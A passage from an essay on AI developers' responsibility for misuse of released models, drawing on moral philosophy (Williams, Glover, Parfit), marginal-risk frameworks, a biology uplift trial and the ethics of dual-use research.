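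The excuse that someone else would have supplied the same capability seems to bear more on what is worth doing than on who is to blame. A shopkeeper who sold a crowbar to a declared burglar could say that he would otherwise have bought one at the hardware shop across the road. That would be a poor answer to the family he burgled, but a fairly good reply to someone who wanted her to stop selling crowbars altogether, since any burglars among her customers would simply go to the other shop.

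The claim that someone else would have supplied the same capability is a prediction, and it may be only partly true. Suppose criminals will use the developer's model for ten frauds a month over the next five years, or 600 in all. If the developer holds back, there is an 80 per cent chance that a competitor publishes an equivalent model six months later and a 20 per cent chance that nobody does. The expected number of frauds is then 432 (80 per cent of the 540 that fit into the remaining 54 months). Publishing therefore adds an expected 168 frauds, even though a competitor would very probably have released an equivalent model.

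Competitors' models also differ in how easily people can misuse them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when many companies can build powerful AI, how each one does so matters enormously, because the scope for misuse depends on the developer's safeguards. His position gives him an interest in believing this, but if he is right, a developer can't treat its own model and a competitor's as interchangeable without comparing their safeguards.

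### George and the other chemist

In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a case in which someone else is certain to do the work if the main character refuses. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find a job, so his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist points out that the research will continue regardless. If George refuses, the post will go to someone without scruples who will probably push the research along faster.

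Utilitarians, who judge acts by the happiness that results, should tell George to accept the job, because his family gains and the weapons are developed more slowly. Williams thinks they would also have to find this answer obvious, and he doubts it is even right. They leave out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". They have to accept what Williams calls negative responsibility, on which people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they bring about.

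Williams criticises negative responsibility with another case. An army captain is about to have twenty captives shot, and he offers a visitor named Jim the chance to shoot one and save the rest. If Jim refused and the captain said this left him no alternative, the captain would be lying. He and his soldiers have plans of their own, and Jim's refusal doesn't make them shoot anyone.

By the same reasoning, a developer that holds back doesn't make its competitor publish. Williams therefore gives companies a reason to think they may refuse to release a dangerous model, whatever their rivals do. He doesn't show that George would be to blame for accepting the job. George would have a justification if he took it to slow the research, but not if he wanted the salary and mentioned the zealous rival only when people criticised him. A developer that says "better us than someone careless" is offering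 the same justification, which holds only if its model is harder to misuse than the one it displaces.

Williams's idea also makes it hard for a developer to combine this excuse with the appeal to the fraudster's free choice. If people are specially responsible for their own acts, the developer can say that the fraud was the fraudster's act, but it is then responsible for publishing the weights, whatever a competitor would have done. If only outcomes count, it can say that its release changed nothing, but then the fraudster's free choice is irrelevant.

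### Harms too small to notice

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover treats "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several arguments that a single person's act is insignificant. Few people take it seriously in the cases he has in mind, but he thinks anyone who judges decisions wholly by their consequences will find it very hard to rebut.

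The claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter is easier to answer. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells Glover's example, in which bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch of 100 beans. They feel some guilt about this, so the next week each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody notices the loss of a single bean, so no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone, yet all the plates are empty again.

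Glover replies with the principle of divisibility, which Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) list among the main points of his paper. If it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm. A bandit who takes one bean from each of a hundred villagers has therefore done as much harm as one who eats one villager's whole lunch.

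This works for harms that grow by degrees, but others happen only once a threshold is crossed. An extra vote for a candidate who has already won adds nothing. Help with a crime may be similar, since a criminal who already has a clear explanation from one model gains little from an equally clear one from another.

Parfit (1984) describes two relevant cases in *Reasons and Persons*. In one, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, and together they leave the victims in agony. In the other, two people shoot a man at the same time, and either bullet would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither shooter made the outcome worse, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit's solution is that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it is one of a set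 of acts that together harm people.

Yet Parfit also thinks that people deciding what to do should take account of what others will do anyway. In his example, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four rescuers are enough to raise the lift. A fifth rescuer could join them and claim an equal share of the credit, or twenty lives. If the other four are going anyway, though, the fifth should go elsewhere and save ten other people, because joining would save no one else. A developer deciding how best to prevent fraud should reason the same way. If its competitors have already published equivalent models, it may prevent more fraud by helping banks detect it than by keeping its own weights private.

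The difference an act makes is a good guide to which option has the best results, but a bad test of whether the act is wrong. Parfit's case of the two bullets is an imperfect match for the developer, because both shooters meant to kill, and Parfit says only that an act may be wrong when it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If a release is wrong, it must be for some other reason, such as a failure to take reasonable care.

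The comparison fits even less well if the competitor hasn't published anything. The competitor is then like a gunman who stands by in case another one misses. Only the gunman who kills the victim causes the death, and nobody would excuse him because he had a reliable backup. The NESS condition implies that each cause may count as a contribution even when an outcome has more causes than it needs. Katz argues this about shoppers who buy goods produced by wrongdoing that would have happened without their purchases, but treats how much such a small contribution matters as a separate question.

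### Marginal risk

AI companies and policy researchers usually discuss replaceability in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models, tools and information already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). At the time, they judged that risk low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for sexual images of people who hadn't consented. They note that the framework isn't enough to settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits.

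The availability of alternatives bears directly on whether a release makes the world more dangerous. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says the marginal risk is minimal if the model only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. But comparing the model with those alternatives on the day of release can miss some of the risk, since people may later fine-tune it into something more harmful. Most evaluations don't make the comparison systematically.

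Low marginal risk strengthens the developer's case that publishing the weights was justified, because withholding them would have deprived honest users and protected hardly anyone. It matters much less to whether the developer shares responsibility for a harm done with its model, since the model actually used is still a cause. The developer also still has to explain why it published the weights with refusals that an amateur could remove in an afternoon.

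### Ten small steps

Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1 per cent, and ten companies then release models one after another, each raising that chance by half a percentage point.

| Release | Yearly chance afterwards | Added by this release | Added since before the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Fifth | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Tenth | 6% | 0.5 points | 5 points |

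Bengio and colleagues object to judging releases by marginal risk because small increases can compound into a large one, even if each seems acceptable on its own. Suppose a series of releases raises the expected frequency of a disaster from about once a century to about once in 17 years. The chance of at least one in the next decade then rises from just under 10 per cent to 46 per cent, yet every company can say that its own release added very little.

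Relative increases can hide the problem further. The first release raises the chance of disaster by half, from 1 to 1.5 per cent, and the last raises it by only an eleventh, from 5.5 to 6 per cent, but both add half a percentage point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for this reason, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks. Half a point can still be a large increase. If the disaster would kill a million people, each release adds 5,000 expected deaths a year, and by the principle of divisibility each company has to justify its 5,000.

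The figures also depend on the baseline. Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), distinguish a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available. The last column of the table uses the first, and the column before it uses the second. Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that most mature safety-critical industries judge a system against fixed criteria for acceptable risk, whereas a baseline that moves with each release can let total risk rise undetected.

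A fixed baseline raises a problem of fairness, however. Suppose regulators capped the yearly risk at 5 per cent. The first eight companies would use up the allowance, and the ninth would have to stay out of the market even though its model was no more dangerous than theirs. The limit would protect the public, but regulators would still need a way to divide the allowance among companies, as they do with fishing quotas.

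The blog post *marginal risk is bs* describes another way around limits on marginal risk. A company whose next model would add too much risk can reach the same capability through several smaller releases, each within the limit. The post concedes that adding up the risks can exaggerate the total, because several models may make the same disaster possible. In the extreme case, any one of ten models would raise the chance of disaster by five percentage points, and the other nine would add nothing. Each company could then truthfully say that withdrawing its model would make no difference, even though together the companies had added all five points. Similarly, in Parfit's example, two gunmen together kill a man, though neither makes him worse off given what the other does.

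### A trial with 153 novices

Few researchers have measured how much models improve people's ability to do tasks away from a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in a Massachusetts laboratory from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to work with the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

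The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better on partial measures. Of those with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others, and they took about six fewer days on average. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated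 that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is weak evidence that the models added nothing. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested separate steps with materials provided, so it can't show whether anyone could have carried out a whole project, with or without AI.

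The null result from mid-2025 is even weaker evidence about later models, so a developer releasing a stronger model in late 2026 can't rely on it. Participants often failed at assembling DNA because the models gave them wrong sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer models specialised in biology make far fewer such errors. They warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that leading models could do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

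The trial also did not measure what any one company added. It compared participants who could use three companies' models at once with people who had no AI. Even a large effect would not have shown whether withdrawing one company's models would have made a difference.

### When every competitor has the same excuse

Some developers have written replaceability into the safety frameworks that describe how they manage their models' risks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with such frameworks in October 2025 referred in some way to their models' risk relative to competitors'. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerously capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm this rigorously, judge that the overall risk would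 not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Under Anthropic's version, the company might lower its safeguards because its own addition to the risk would be small, and it would then press the American government to act.

A developer has some reason to lower its safeguards when a competitor offers the same capability with weaker ones, since precautions are expensive and may achieve little if criminals can go elsewhere. But Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out that lowering safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both. They doubt that these conditions usually hold. A developer may also misjudge a competitor's safeguards, many of which it can't see. The practice would look odd in other industries. An airline, for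 example, would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to let it cut back on safety because more people had died on another airline's flights.

A prediction about competitors can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two developers would each prefer that neither published a certain model, but each will publish if it expects the other to. If both expect publication, both publish, and each can then correctly say that the other would have done it anyway, even though neither would have published if both had expected restraint. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly warns that a company that includes its competitors' expected models in its calculations may behave recklessly because it expects them to be reckless.

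If a third company would publish regardless of what the others do, the prediction that someone else would supply the capability is true whether or not anyone relies on it. Anyone assessing the excuse therefore has to ask why the competitor would have published. If it feared being left behind, the developer offering the excuse may have been one of the reasons.

There is some experimental evidence of this dynamic. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. Company directors, unlike players in a simplified game, face laws, colleagues and journalists, but directors who are behind have much the same temptation.

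A leading developer's statements and actions also influence others. Williams thought that George's choice would set no precedent because George had no public role, but an AI company with a published framework does have a public role. The Pomona notes on Glover describe a worry that people would use "it makes no difference" to rationalise terrible behaviour, and a suggestion that those who accept the idea should keep it among a few experts. Developers can hardly do that when they announce in advance that they may loosen their own safeguards if a competitor lapses.

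Thompson objects that everyone involved could use the excuse that someone else would have done the same, and this applies to competitors too. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine's operator could say that he would have fallen ill without the exposure at that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable for failing to protect him. This is good evidence that careful people don't let wrongdoers use one another's conduct as an excuse, but the operators had a recognised duty to their workers, and it is less clear what a developer owes to strangers.

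Companies can compete without neglecting safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that drug companies compete fiercely to reach the market first but rarely do so by lowering safety standards, because regulators demand extensive testing from all of them and failures are costly. Where no such rules exist, Parfit describes another solution, in which each party promises to hold back if the others promise too. He thinks it is hard to get everyone in a large group to agree, but few companies can build the strongest models. A developer that believes its competitors would publish anyway can test that belief by offering them such a promise or supporting rules that bind them all.

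## What does the ethics of dual-use research require before release?

A developer that can't excuse itself by pointing to its competitors still has to decide whether to release its model and what to do beforehand. Biologists face much the same decision about findings that could help people cure or spread a disease, and philosophers have developed several accounts of what scientists owe the public before they publish.

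The standard example is an Australian experiment on the mousepox virus. Parts of Australia suffer periodic plagues of mice, and the researchers hoped to make the animals infertile by adding a gene to a mild strain of the virus. To their surprise, the altered virus killed mice, including some that were naturally resistant and some that were vaccinated. The researchers published the result in 2001. Critics feared that terrorists could use the same technique to create a form of smallpox that defeated the vaccine.

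Researchers who intend no harm have a reason to carry out work that could do a great deal of good, but also a reason not to if someone else could use it to kill. Miller and Selgelid (2007) call this the dual-use dilemma in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*. Governments face it too, because they must protect both the health and the security of their citizens.

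Nearly any knowledge can serve some bad purpose, so scientists need a way to pick out the dangerous cases. The US National Research Council proposed one in a 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink Report. Its authors listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", which would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective
2. make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
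3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
4. make a pathogen spread more easily
5. change which species a pathogen can infect
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
7. help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

Miller and Selgelid add four more kinds of experiment to the list: sequencing a pathogen's genes, building a pathogen from scratch, any experiment with smallpox, and reviving a pathogen from the past. They expect reviewers to forbid some experiments on the list and allow others under strict conditions.

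A list like this works best when scientists know what their experiment will do, and the mousepox researchers didn't. Under the stricter arrangements Miller and Selgelid discuss, scientists would therefore submit both their plans and any unexpected findings for review.

Reviewers can choose a middle option between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Miller and Selgelid suggest that scientists could publish a dangerous result without the details needed to repeat the experiment, and share those details only with colleagues who have security clearance and can check the work. They call this kind of solution "designing-in ethics" because it creates a new option instead of forcing a choice between two bad ones. But a skilled reader may be able to work out the method from the result alone.

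### Who should decide?

Miller and Selgelid compare five arrangements, which run from leaving scientists alone to putting the government in charge.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether research goes ahead | Who decides what to publish | Compulsory rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scientists | The researcher | The researcher and the journal's editor | None |
| Institutions | A university committee, or the company or government centre | Researchers and editors at universities, the institution elsewhere | Physical safety and security |
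| Institutions and government | As above | As above | Also licences, staff checks and training |
| Independent authority | University and other committees, with the authority having the last word | The same | Much the same |
| Government | Committees, with the government having the last word | The same | The same |

They reject self-rule because it leaves the public unprotected, and full government control because it gives too little weight to freedom of inquiry. Institutional control alone also seems too weak to them, since nobody would license laboratories or check their staff. They see no decisive reason to prefer one of the remaining two options over the other.

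The Fink Report favored letting scientists govern themselves on publication. Selgelid (2009), in *Governance of dual-use research*, gives three reasons to doubt this approach. To judge the mousepox paper, the researchers and editors needed to know whether terrorists could get smallpox, and governments keep such information secret. Scientists also need publications to advance their careers. And people who do science for a living probably value it more highly, relative to security, than others would. But Selgelid thinks officials have the opposite bias and may not understand a finding's scientific value.

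These reasons apply at least as well to AI companies. A developer knows more about its model than any official does, but it doesn't know which criminal groups are looking for such a model, and it may lose customers or investors by holding it back. A developer that decides alone whether its model is safe to publish is in the same position as the scientist in the first row of the table.

### When a duty arises

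The arrangement determines who decides, but scientists also need to know when they have a duty to act. In *Taking due care* (2008), Frida Kuhlau, an ethicist at Uppsala University, and her colleagues tested proposed duties against criteria for preventable harm. According to the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, where she wrote her thesis, Kuhlau concludes that scientists should always consider how their work might do harm, report worrying activities, and sometimes limit what they publish. She also thinks they need training in ethics to do this well, according to Uppsala University's *Scientists have a responsibility for research that can be used to harm* (2013).

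Kuhlau and colleagues state a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against grave harms without waiting for proof. In their version, as quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, when "serious and credible concern exists" that well-intentioned work in the life sciences threatens human health and security, the scientific community must develop precautions and follow them.

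This condition is fairly demanding. The concern must be credible and not just frightening, but scientists can't wait for a terrorist to act on it. Nobody has to show that the researchers meant any harm. The duty falls on the whole community, so one scientist can't discharge it alone. It requires precautions, which need not mean abandoning the work.

The developer in the running example meets most of this condition. The concern that someone will strip out a model's refusals is credible, because people have done it repeatedly. Whether it is serious depends on whether one considers a single fraud victim who loses $500 or all the victims together.

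The philosopher Steve Clarke asks what the precautionary principle adds to an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, which would already take a serious and plausible risk into account. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* objects instead that the principle doesn't tell scientists what to do. It also argues that scientists can't be relied on to compare risks and benefits on their own, because they are biased and their knowledge is limited. It proposes dividing the responsibility between scientists and bodies better able to make an unbiased assessment.

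Kuhlau and colleagues can reply to Clarke that comparing costs and benefits shows which option is best, but not who should carry it out. Their principle makes the scientific community responsible, though it leaves open how much precaution is enough.

### Forge's two tiers

John Forge's wide view of responsibility covers harms that scientists foresaw or should have foreseen. His chapter in Rappert and Selgelid's collection divides scientists' duties into two tiers. The first requires them not to do research with harmful outcomes, and anyone who breaks this requirement needs a justification. The second encourages them to do research that prevents harm, but they don't have to justify not doing it.

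Forge takes this structure from the moral philosopher Bernard Gert. Morality can impartially require us not to harm anyone, because we can meet that requirement towards everyone at once, but when we help people, limited time and money force us to favour some over others.

Suppose a scientist wants to study a pathogen to find a cure, but the same knowledge would let someone make the pathogen deadlier. The second tier counts in favour of the project and the first counts against it. Because the first is stricter, she may go ahead only if she can justify the risk, and she must keep control of the results. If there is a real danger of misuse, Forge thinks she should share them with a network of trusted colleagues instead of publishing them. He gives the freedom to do research no special status, whereas Miller and Selgelid regard it as a human right that the right to life can override.

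Forge admits that providing the means to harm isn't the same as harming, so a strict rule against harmful research needs a further argument to cover research that other people use to do harm. He finds that argument fairly easy to supply for weapons research, where the purpose of the work is to make tools for hurting people. The argument is harder to make for a general-purpose model, whose developer can truthfully deny having that purpose.

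The two tiers also give very little weight to the harm caution can do. A scientist who shelves a cure breaks no rule, even if thousands of people die without it. Forge can reply that the disease killed them, not the scientist, but that will not satisfy anyone who thinks deaths from withholding research should count as much as deaths from its misuse.

### Five thousand lives against a hundred thousand

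Thomas Douglas, another contributor to the collection, starts by counting them equally. In his simplified example, a scientist is deciding whether to look for a way to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. If she goes ahead, there is a 50 per cent chance that her results lead to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5 per cent chance that terrorists use them in an attack that kills 100,000. If she doesn't, neither will happen.

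Douglas multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

| Outcome | Probability | Lives saved minus lives lost | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 47.5% | 5,000 | 2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | 2.5% | −100,000 | −2,500 |
| Both | 2.5% | −95,000 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 47.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | −2,500 |

Going ahead has an expected loss of 2,500 lives, while holding back has an expected loss of zero. She should therefore hold back, even though the vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack.

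The break-even point is easy to find. If *v* is the probability of the vaccine and *a* the probability of the attack, going ahead is better than holding back when

5,000 × *v* > 100,000 × *a*

Dividing both sides by 100,000 gives *a* < *v*/20. The attack has to be less than one-twentieth as likely as the vaccine, because it would kill twenty times as many people as the vaccine would save. With a 50 per cent chance of a vaccine, the chance of an attack must be below 2.5 per cent. Even if the vaccine were certain, a 5 per cent chance of an attack would rule out a net gain.

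In Douglas's example, the attack kills as many people with a vaccine as without one, even though the vaccine is for the virus the terrorists would release. If the vaccine halved the deaths, the expected loss would fall from 2,500 lives to 1,250. Research that helps attackers may also help defenders, and a complete calculation would include both effects.

Douglas acknowledges that in real cases somebody else might make the discovery anyway, so the scientist is choosing between two gambles. If there is an 80 per cent chance that another team would produce the same results with the same consequences, holding back has an expected loss of 2,000 lives (80 per cent of 2,500), compared with 2,500 for going ahead. The difference between the two choices falls from 2,500 lives to 500, but holding back is still better. It would be worse only if the other team were more likely to let the results reach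 terrorists or less likely to produce a vaccine.

He also points out that scientists usually have more than two options. Suppose that sharing the method only with vetted laboratories would reduce the chance of a vaccine from 50 to 40 per cent and the chance of an attack from 5 to 1 per cent. The expected result is then 2,000 lives saved and 1,000 lost, a net gain of 1,000. Miller and Selgelid's search for a third option can thus turn a project with an expected net loss of lives into one with an expected net gain.

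### Objections to the sum

Douglas considers six criticisms of the procedure and asks how far he would have to amend it if each were correct.

The first problem is that no single scale measures everything of value. Counting lives leaves out illness, fear, lost privacy, and whether benefits and harms are fairly distributed. The second is that scientists often lack good evidence for the probabilities, or even a full list of possible outcomes. To address both, he proposes calculating with the best available scale and estimates, but treating the answer as an imperfect guide. For instance, a scientist might count years of healthy life instead of lives, and then consider separately whether anything left out should change her mind.

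The next two problems concern the people who calculate expected value. They may exaggerate dangers they have recently experienced, or effects on themselves, and they may hardly distinguish between a harm to a thousand people and a harm to a million. Calculating carefully also takes time and expertise that they could use for something else. Douglas suggests correcting for known biases, for example by giving extra weight to catastrophes if people tend to underrate them. Scientists could also follow simple rules in ordinary cases and leave the difficult ones to a committee. Expected value would then remain the standard for a right decision, even if hardly anybody calculated it.

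The last two criticisms challenge the standard itself. The first is that many people would rather avoid a gamble with an equal chance of a great good and an equally great evil, although its expected value is zero. The second is that the sum ignores how the scientist is connected to the harm. She intends the vaccine but not the attack, which will happen only if someone else freely chooses to carry it out. Douglas doesn't decide whether these criticisms succeed. He would start with the unamended sum and let anyone with a good argument give some outcomes more or less weight.

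The scientist's choice can depend on the size of these weights. Suppose she counts each death in the attack as half a death, because the terrorists would be the killers. The expected loss falls from 5,000 to 2,500, which equals the expected gain from the vaccine, so with any larger discount she should go ahead. If she is instead so averse to catastrophe that she counts each death in the attack double, she should go ahead only if the attack is less than one-fortieth as likely as the vaccine. The old dispute about intervening agency therefore becomes a dispute about how much to discount these deaths, and people who disagree about the scientist's choice can at least see how far apart they are.

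The victims of an attack are harmed just as much even if a developer discounts their deaths because a terrorist chose to kill them. Such a discount makes sense as a measure of the scientist's blame, but it is much harder to defend as a reason for a regulator to let the project go ahead.

### When the probabilities are guesses

Douglas chose his figures for illustration, and a real scientist might have no idea whether the chance of an attack was 5 per cent or 5 in a million. Miller and Selgelid doubt that anyone could have predicted the mousepox result. They add that terrorists react to what governments do, so past rates of attack may be a poor guide to future ones.

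Suppose experts can say only that the chance of an attack is between 1 and 10 per cent. The scientist's project then has an expected gain of 1,500 lives at 1 per cent and an expected loss of 7,500 at 10 per cent. The break-even point of 2.5 per cent lies inside the range, so the calculation can't settle whether the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. Michael Smithson, a psychologist who also wrote for the collection, warns decision-makers not to hide this uncertainty by picking a single figure, because they will then treat it as exact.

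One sensible response is to look for an option that does well across the whole range of expert estimates. Suppose sharing the method only with vetted laboratories always cuts the chance of an attack to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, and still leaves a 40 per cent chance of a vaccine. Its expected result then ranges from a gain of 1,800 lives to zero, depending on which expert is right, so in expectation it is never worse than abandoning the project.

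Smithson shows that a middle option also helps when the probabilities are known. In one of his examples, the decision-maker's values imply allowing research freely when the chance of misuse is below about 9 per cent, regulating it between 9 and 33 per cent, and banning it above that. Someone with the same values who could only allow or ban the research would take no precautions until the chance of misuse reached about 31 per cent. People who present a release as a choice between publishing and withholding may therefore be less cautious than their own values call for.

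Listing possible misuses introduces error into risk estimates. Smithson describes a study in which people judged a possible cause of a car's failure to start as more probable when it was named than when it was included in a catch-all category. Experts who list the misuses they can think of will probably underestimate the probability of the ones they can't. Smithson suggests asking one group of experts for the chance of any harm at all, and another for the chance of each harm on a list that includes an entry for unforeseen kinds. The two totals would give rough lower and upper estimates of the chance of harm.

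### A duty that scientists share

A scientist working alone can do little to prevent misuse, which is one reason Seumas Miller treats prevention as a collective responsibility. He describes science as joint action, in which many people contribute to an end that none could achieve alone. Some devise experiments and others repeat them, and nobody can claim to know that a drug cures cancer until others have confirmed it. Miller argues that because scientists produce dangerous knowledge jointly, they ought to prevent its misuse jointly too.

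The duty rests on the "no means to harm principle", under which people should not foreseeably provide the means to do great harm, even unintentionally, to others who will do it given the chance. The principle has exceptions, such as supplying guns to the police.

Miller accepts that a later person's act may reduce the responsibility of those who supplied the means, but doesn't think it necessarily removes it. Their responsibility may disappear if the harm was improbable, far in the future and dependent on many other people. He also distinguishes joint responsibility for a harm from joint responsibility for failing to take precautions against it, and thinks many dual-use cases are of the second kind. In the running example, the developer's staff jointly failed to take a precaution if they never tested how easily someone could remove the model's refusals, even though they didn't jointly defraud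 anybody.

Competition tempts scientists, like AI developers, to neglect this duty. Those who work for companies may have no say, university researchers compete for status and funding, and governments don't want their own industries to fall behind. Miller therefore thinks individual conscience is not enough, and he considers compulsory training, security rules, licences and limits on publication at the institutional, national and global levels. He also notes that secretive researchers can exploit open science by reading others' work without publishing their own. People who build on published weights can likewise benefit from openness while keeping their own work secret.

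Williams-Jones, in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, objects that debates about dual use focus on researchers' intentions and overlook institutions, funders and governments. Institutions and funders decide which projects happen and what researchers gain from them, while governments often make rules only after a technology has spread. Williams-Jones would ask who is in a position to notice a risk, and whether they are able and willing to act on it. Treating dual use as an accusation against researchers also discourages them from talking about risks.

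The objection is a good one against anyone who thinks good intentions clear a scientist of responsibility, as a careless reading of double effect might suggest. It is weaker against Forge, Douglas and Miller, who all look beyond intentions, although Forge does address his two tiers to individual scientists. It also applies differently to AI. In biology, a university employs the researcher, a public body funds her work and a journal publishes it, so each can assume that another has checked for danger. An AI developer often both employs the researchers and publishes their work, so it has fewer others to blame. Its investors act as the funders, and could make their money conditional on proper testing before release.

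### From findings to models

The framework fits open-weight release best, because publishing weights is as irreversible as publishing a scientific result. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons, break into computers or run a scam correspond to experiments of concern. Miller and Selgelid also distinguish results that someone could use directly for harm from results that would first need much more research. Likewise, a model that already gives a criminal usable help calls for more caution than one that would need months of expert work before it could.

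Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, recommends applying dual-use assessment early in AI research because AI is so difficult to govern later. One obstacle is what Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls scientific isolationism, the view that scientists may make decisions without morally appraising how people are likely to use the results. A developer's researchers might take this view and leave misuse to the lawyers. But by the time the lawyers see a finished model, the researchers have already chosen its training data and perhaps taught it dangerous skills that are hard to remove.

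The first difficulty in applying the framework is the kind of harm involved. Miller reserves the term "dual use" for new means of doing harm on a very large scale, which excludes a baseball bat, even though it can be used as a weapon. By this standard, a model that helped to create a pandemic would count, but one that helped the fraudster take $500 from each of a thousand people probably wouldn't, since posing as a relative is an old trick. Most misuse of general-purpose models makes old crimes cheaper to commit, and the total harm can be large even if no single crime is. Douglas's procedure handles this better because it allows for a harmful use that occurs many times.

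Suppose 10,000 people download the weights and ten of them are fraudsters, as in the earlier example. If each fraudster takes $500,000 that they would not have taken without the model, the expected loss is $5 million. The other 9,990 users must gain about $500 each on average for the release to break even. That is not much for a small firm that uses the model every day, so the sum may well favour release. But adding up gains and losses this way lets the firm's gain cancel a pensioner's loss, which is the sort of unfairness that Douglas's first objection is about.

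Releasing the weights can be unjustified even if it does more good than withholding them. If stronger refusals would prevent two thirds of the frauds, they would save victims about $3.3 million. A developer that could have built them for much less can't justify releasing the weaker version on the grounds that it did more good than harm.

In *Dual-use decision making*, Evans (2015) argues that multiplying harms and benefits by their likelihood also neglects the social setting in which people use a technology. Some abilities are valuable mainly because others lack them. A model that writes convincing lies is less useful to a fraudster once banks have a model that recognises those lies, so releasing it before then could do more harm than releasing it afterwards.

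A general-purpose model also has far more uses than a table like Douglas's could list. The flu research had two possible consequences, and the scientist could give each a probability. A developer would need thousands of rows and would probably underestimate the risk from any uses it left out. It is more practical to assess a few broad abilities, such as impersonation or finding flaws in software, although the developer then has to guess how people will combine them.

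The most important difference between a model and a scientific paper is that developers can train a model to refuse. A paper gives the same information to a doctor and a terrorist, which is why Douglas defines the dual-use problem as one in which any option that makes good uses more likely also makes bad uses more likely. A model can explain how a vaccine works and still refuse to help with an attack. Where refusals work, developers have a duty to build them and face no dilemma. The dilemma remains for requests that look the same whoever makes them, and for published models whose refusals somebody will remove.

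Finally, scientists can't withdraw a finding once people have read it, but a developer can still correct a hosted model. Smithson notes that people solve repeated dilemmas more easily than single ones, because they can learn from earlier rounds. Suppose a developer expects its model to contribute to 10 frauds a month, but the true figure is 100. If the model is hosted, and the developer notices and fixes the problem after three months, the model will have contributed to 300 frauds. If the developer has published the weights, and criminals go on using them at the same rate for five years, the total will be 6,000. A developer therefore has much more reason to check its estimate before release if it plans to publish the weights.

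## What does gain-of-function research show about responsibility for misuse?

In 2011, two teams finished research very similar to that of Douglas's imaginary flu scientist. Scientists and governments have argued since then about who should be held responsible for the dangers of such research, and the United States has rewritten its rules on it several times.

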